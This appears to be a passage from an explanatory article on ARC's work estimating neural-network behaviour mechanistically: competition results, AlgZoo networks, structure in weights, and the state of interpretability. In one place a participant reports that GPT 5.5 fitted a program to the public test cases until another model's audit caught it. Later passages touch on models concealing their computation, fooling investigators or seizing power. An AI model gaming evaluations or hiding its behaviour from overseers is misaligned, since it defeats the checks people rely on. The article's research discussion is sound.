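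The top of the leaderboard is less well understood. Two entries had scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far lower than the published methods could explain. Both disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard in August, and jamesrahenry described them as "removed, not explained". The new leader, ednacob, had an MSE of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the best Kerdock entries' MSE, and had published no method. Given Heraty's limit, a fixed set of about 66,000 directions probably doesn't explain ednacob's result.

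Overfitting to the public test networks was a concern. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. The participant violeta reported that GPT 5.5 had fitted a program to the public cases until an audit by another model caught it. AIcrowd's official ranking uses fresh networks for this reason.

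Most participants published nothing. According to one write-up, 864 of the 1,405 submissions had scored better than the one it describes, and nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. The published evidence therefore shows what some good methods can do but doesn't identify the best ones.

### Wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, and said they did so to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. They also required programs to do all their computation through AIcrowd's FLOP counter. In Phase 1, programs could use other software, whose running time AIcrowd converted into FLOPs.

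The change reversed the ranking of the methods. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026) describes a third-order program that used a quarter of the budget and had an MSE of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. The program's score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ was about 200 times better than plain sampling's, but it ranked only about tenth on 10 September.

ARC's factorized third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget on these networks, because each layer's contribution to the third-order cumulants has to pass through every later layer. 504aldo rearranged the calculation so that each contribution needs four matrix products per layer instead of seven, and compressed contributions more than four layers old. Dropping the old contributions would have raised the error about fiftyfold.

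Adding some fourth-order information halved the error. One large table was nearly proportional to the covariance matrix except on the diagonal, so the program replaces the table with that matrix multiplied by one number per layer. 504aldo fitted these numbers to eight public networks and doesn't know why the proportionality holds. Claude wrote all the code under human direction, which the rules allowed. ARC had encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to see how far they could get on a well-defined research problem.

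Participants' figures from the two phases are easier to compare as equivalent numbers of random runs:

| Network (width × layers) | Method | Computation, in runs | Accuracy, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 32 | Second-order propagation | 520 | 620 |
| 256 × 32 | Third-order propagation | 197,000 | 5,800 |
| 256 × 32 | Compressed fourth order | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| 256 × 32 | Kerdock directions with fewer units | 27,000 | 161,000 |
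| 1,024 × 16 | Second-order propagation | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| 1,024 × 16 | Third order with some fourth-order terms | 17,000 | 3.7 million |

The leaders on 10 September had slightly lower errors than 504aldo and used only about 15% of the budget. Their methods were unknown, but better-placed inputs alone are unlikely to explain such scores. Two participants estimated that, for the Phase 1 networks, even a rule exact for polynomials of very high degree would reduce the error of random sampling only about tenfold.

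Phase 2 closed on 17 October. As of early December 2026, ARC and AIcrowd do not appear to have published official results for either phase, although a participant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd's timeline lists a session at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 11–12 December.

### ARC's expectation after two phases

The results for narrow, deep networks went against ARC's expectation. The best documented Phase 1 entries all ran the network on tens of thousands of inputs. A method that uses a Kerdock set needs no randomness, but it is still sampling in ARC's sense, because it estimates the average over all inputs from the outputs on some of them. In wide, shallow networks, the calculated estimates won by a large margin, as the theory had suggested.

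ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithm, so Phase 1 can't refute it. The matching sampling principle also requires an estimator only to match plain sampling up to a constant factor, and Team Puffi's compressed method came within a factor of 2.5 at one budget. The harder requirement is that the estimator keep improving as the budget grows. At width 256 and 32 layers, going from second to third order multiplied the computation by 380 but reduced the error only ninefold, whereas 380 times as many random runs would reduce it 380-fold. Nobody has published a calculation that avoids this problem. ARC has also argued that the principle should extend to any unbiased sampling program. A randomly rotated Kerdock set is such a program, and the compressed method scored about 15 times worse than it did.

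Some of the progress also came from fitted constants, which ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) list as less interesting to ARC. Team Puffi fitted its coefficients to 160 networks. An estimate from such a program relies on both the weights and the assumption that new networks resemble the ones used for fitting. That assumption is reasonable when all the networks are drawn at random from the same distribution, but constants fitted to random networks may be wrong for a trained one.

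## From random to trained networks (2025–2026)

Cumulant propagation can drop high-order cumulants in wide random networks because the products of weights behind them have random signs and mostly cancel. ARC acknowledges that its method relies on random weights for this reason. Training adjusts all the weights to serve one objective, so products that used to cancel may add up, and particular high-order cumulants can matter more than the low-order ones the algorithm keeps.

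Suppose a network has learned to multiply four independent standard Gaussian inputs, and its last unit applies a ReLU to z = x₁x₂x₃x₄. The mean, variance and third cumulant of z are 0, 1 and 0, the same as for a standard Gaussian. An algorithm that stops at third order therefore estimates an average output of 0.399, but the true average is 0.203. The fourth cumulant of z is 3⁴ − 3 = 78, while a Gaussian's is zero. Adding the usual fourth-order correction makes the estimate worse, changing it to −0.90 even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

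### A trained layer on top of a random one

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights concerns an MLP with n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer and a single output. The first-layer weights W stay random, and only the second-layer weights v are trained. In one version of the problem, v can be anything, and the estimator has to match sampling on average over W. In the other, v comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples. An explaining algorithm has to turn the full record of the training run into advice, in time proportional to the record's length.

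Let f(x) be the number that enters the final activation function. Given the cumulants of f(x), the estimator could calculate the average output. ARC approximates f by a polynomial written in terms of Hermite polynomials. The degree-1 coefficients form a list, the degree-2 coefficients a matrix, and the degree-d coefficients a tensor, which is a table with d indices. These tensors are the advice. For the product of four inputs, only the degree-4 tensor is nonzero, so the advice would contain exactly the structure that third-order propagation misses.

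The cumulants of f follow from the tensors. If f has degree 2, it can be written as f(x) = a·x + xᵀBx − tr(B), where a is a list, B is a symmetric matrix and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Then

variance = |a|² + 2 tr(B²),
third cumulant = 6aᵀBa + 8 tr(B³).

Each term multiplies copies of the tensors and sums over shared indices. In aᵀBa, the copies form a chain with B in the middle, and in tr(B³), three copies of B form a ring. Tensors with more indices can be joined in many more ways, and a general f requires an infinite sum of such terms.

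In November 2025 that sum was the unsolved step. ARC had found that the advice can hold all the required tensors as long as the number of samples to be matched, 1/ε², is below the number of hidden units. It also believed it could learn the tensors alongside SGD. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC needed a faster way to compute the terms and a way to recognise the negligible ones.

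Using the tensors as advice also fits awkwardly with the matching sampling principle. ARC's formal version treats W as the context, so the advice has to be chosen before W, but the tensors depend on W as well as v. Advice written after seeing W could simply contain the average output.

ARC wasn't sure that a solution would be fast in practice, because the algorithm would probably be complicated. It also called the setting fairly narrow, since it excludes deeper networks and networks with both layers trained. As of mid-November 2026, ARC's blog had no post announcing a solution.

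### Trained networks small enough to take apart

ARC has also tried to explain very small trained networks by hand. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a public collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For example, in the sequence 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the answer is the first position.

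These networks are recurrent, so they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step. When a new number x arrives, the hidden units h change to

ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x),

and after the last number, another matrix turns h into a logit for each position.

ARC takes explaining such a network to mean estimating its accuracy mechanistically. Assuming that a network picks one of ten positions at random gives a mechanistic estimate of 10%, though a very poor one. ARC compares the estimate's squared error with the squared error of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate can be right by luck, ARC averages the error over copies of the network with noise added to the weights. A better test, which takes more computation, averages the error over networks trained from different random seeds.

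ARC also has a stricter standard, based on surprise accounting. It considers a network fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no larger than the amount of optimisation used to select the weights.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden units and 10 weights, and it compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁. ARC built an ideal version by hand. After the first number, its hidden units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second, they hold

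ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

Only the first is positive when x₁ is larger, and only the second when x₀ is larger, so which one is positive determines the answer.

The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two logits is a linear function of the inputs in each of six regions of the plane. In four of them, comparing two coefficients shows that the answer is always right. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, the coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers. The network is wrong in two thin wedges whose angles add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, so its error rate is about 1 in 13,000.

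That calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The calculation's surprise is 40 bits, with 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons and about 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimisation that selected the network, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

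Checking every region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For a 32-weight network that reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling. This is the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands.

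The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights and reads ten numbers, with an accuracy of 95.3%. Two of its 16 hidden units keep track of the largest number so far. If they hold A and B, then a new number x changes them to approximately

A → ReLU(A + B), B → ReLU(x − A − B).

The two units both start at 0. The sequence 3, 1, 5 takes them to 0 and 3, then 3 and 0, then 3 and 2, and their sum is always the maximum so far. Three more units compute related quantities, including the maximum with one recent number left out. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a larger network that is right 99% of the time.

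That accounts for only five of the trained network's hidden units. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC hasn't worked out how the approximations affect the accuracy. ARC has therefore learned a lot about the network but doesn't have an adequate estimate of its accuracy. A thousand random runs estimate the accuracy with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has posed it as a public challenge.

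In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote in August 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be "a huge milestone". One reader replied, claiming to have calculated the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights. The reported result, 0.953019, exactly matched the sampled value. The code is private, and the exact match is a reason for doubt, because a sampled value has random error and an independent calculation would normally differ from it in the last few digits. The reader's method may have sorted the errors in the sample by cause, which doesn't predict how many errors there will be.

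The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The Max-of-4 transformer has 8,320 weights, about 19 times as many, yet people can describe its algorithm in a sentence.

### Describing the weights as structure plus randomness

ARC wants a method that works on networks of any size without a person examining each unit. If its theorem for random networks is the base case of an induction, the inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice every time training changes the weights. If the advice was good enough before a training step, the updated advice should be good enough afterwards.

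One proposal is for the advice to describe a new probability distribution for the weights. A trained network is a very unusual draw from independent Gaussian weights, but it might be a typical draw from a more structured distribution. For example, if a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix were a rank-one matrix plus random noise, 2,000 numbers would describe the rank-one part and a single variance would describe the noise. An estimator could handle the rank-one part explicitly and treat the noise much as cumulant propagation treats a random network.

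The division won't always be so clear. Even the leftover noise in the Max-of-4 network had some weak structure, and good advice would have to include such structure when it affects the answer.

A description of this kind compresses the weights, so ARC has looked to the theory of compression for a definition of structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a string of a million zeros has very low complexity. This measure doesn't separate structure from randomness, because a random string has the highest complexity, about its own length, but no structure to describe.

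Sophistication is meant to separate structure from noise. Roughly, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. For a random string, the set can be all strings of that length, which a very short program can specify. For a network's weights, the program would describe the structured distribution, and the remaining bits would be the noise.

A useful description also has to be quick to use. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, so a short program can reproduce the network. But running that program means repeating the training. Winer suggests the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, though he describes these ideas as half-baked.

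ARC admits that compressing the weights doesn't quite work as stated. Suppose a network first applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to some of its own weights and uses the output to control the rest of the computation. The output might have obvious structure even though the weights look random to any efficient program. Advice describing the weights as random would then be misleading. The estimator would need a compressed description of the output, so the advice has to cover both the weights and what the network computes from them.

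### Why finished weights may not be enough

Cryptography gives a more general reason to doubt that anyone can always find the structure in finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program without changing its behaviour, is possible. As Winer describes it, an observer with a realistic amount of computing time could learn nothing from the scrambled code except what the program outputs for each input. If someone scrambled a neural network this way, having its weights would be no more useful than being able to run it.

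This is a worst case, since ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate anything. ARC takes it seriously because it wants estimates that remain accurate even if a model has learned to conceal what it is doing. Its solution is to watch the training run and record each new piece of structure as it appears. Winer writes that ARC believes this is necessary for tools to withstand an adversary.

He also sees a connection with compression that ARC doesn't fully understand. A training run and the short program in the AlphaZero example both produce the network. Recording the training run and searching for the short program may turn out to be closely related ways of describing the same structure.

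Watching training would help a developer but not someone who has only downloaded the finished weights. It also works only if finding explanations can keep pace with training. Christiano calls this assumption ARC's riskier bet. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He is optimistic because mathematicians could reliably explain by hand the thousands of phenomena they discovered by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. ARC is prepared to give up any method that scales worse than training itself.

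### Inputs known only through examples

Even a perfect explanation of a network's weights would not specify which inputs the network receives. In all of ARC's solved cases, the inputs come from a simple known distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of requests people send to a chatbot. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended David Matolcsi's posts to readers interested in objections to ARC's plans. Matolcsi had objected that some correlations exist only in the data.

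Winer now accepts sampling for this part of the problem. How often people ask for homework help, for example, can only be found by measuring it. He argues that sampling is safe here because gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature in this way. The estimator can therefore learn about the data from examples, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. The argument is weaker for inputs that people write to make a model misbehave.

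Learning the input distribution first can make better use of the examples. Suppose each input is a single Gaussian number with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and the network outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average output is 0.135%. Running the network on 1,000 examples and averaging the outputs gives a standard error of 0.116 percentage points, almost as large as the true average. Using the same examples to estimate the input's mean, then calculating the probability from the Gaussian formula, gives a standard error of 0.014 points. Direct averaging would need about 69,000 examples to do as well.

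Nearly all of this gain comes from knowing that the distribution is Gaussian. If the real distribution had a longer upper tail, the calculated probability would be too low, and more examples would not correct it. For realistic data, Winer suggests starting from much richer families of distributions, such as those a generative diffusion model can produce. Christiano likewise expects to describe the real world with learned models, so how well those models generalise would also matter. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on these problems, though it now sees them as definite technical questions.

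### Explanations that nobody reads

Most interpretability researchers want people to understand what a network is doing, even if only in part. ARC wants a complete explanation that an algorithm can use, and doesn't expect anyone to be able to read it. Christiano says ARC never expects to leave out fine detail to make an explanation manageable, and would use more computation instead.

He describes what success would mean for a chess-playing network. Given the rules, the weights of both players and suitable advice, an estimator would predict how often the network wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. A person wouldn't learn chess from the advice. If the network had stopped trying to win in certain positions, its estimated chance of winning would fall in those positions, although the results wouldn't include any concept of "trying".

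Developers could similarly estimate the chance that investigating an incident would reveal something terribly wrong. Christiano expects this estimate to jump if a model started trying to seize power, unless the model could fool the investigators. But somebody has to define what counts as terribly wrong. Another reader of Christiano's post objected that nothing in the weights determines which behaviour serves people's intentions, so even a complete account of the computation wouldn't supply the right question.

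ARC once hoped to avoid part of this problem with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good but comes from an unusual mechanism. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and it is mostly on hold.

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable practical results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully. It now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and investigations of why a model misbehaved.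 The team made this change partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Neural networks may also be easier for people to understand than researchers had thought. Many had concluded that individual units mix unrelated concepts, citing one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread this evidence. He had found almost no understandable units in the last layer of the best-known early example of such a network. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of that layer's units easy to interpret.

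Such partial understanding can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual units in open language models and used them to detect harmful text. The units generally worked better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped show that most tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it.

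None of this produces a bound on average performance. In AlgZoo's 432-weight network, people can interpret the units that track the maximum, but that doesn't determine how often the network is right. Calculating that from the weights would also require accounting for the less interpretable units and for the errors in every approximate description. ARC's approach is aimed at this problem but hasn't solved it for a network of 432 weights, and language models have billions or trillions. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November, Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He had written in August that if ARC's bets fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
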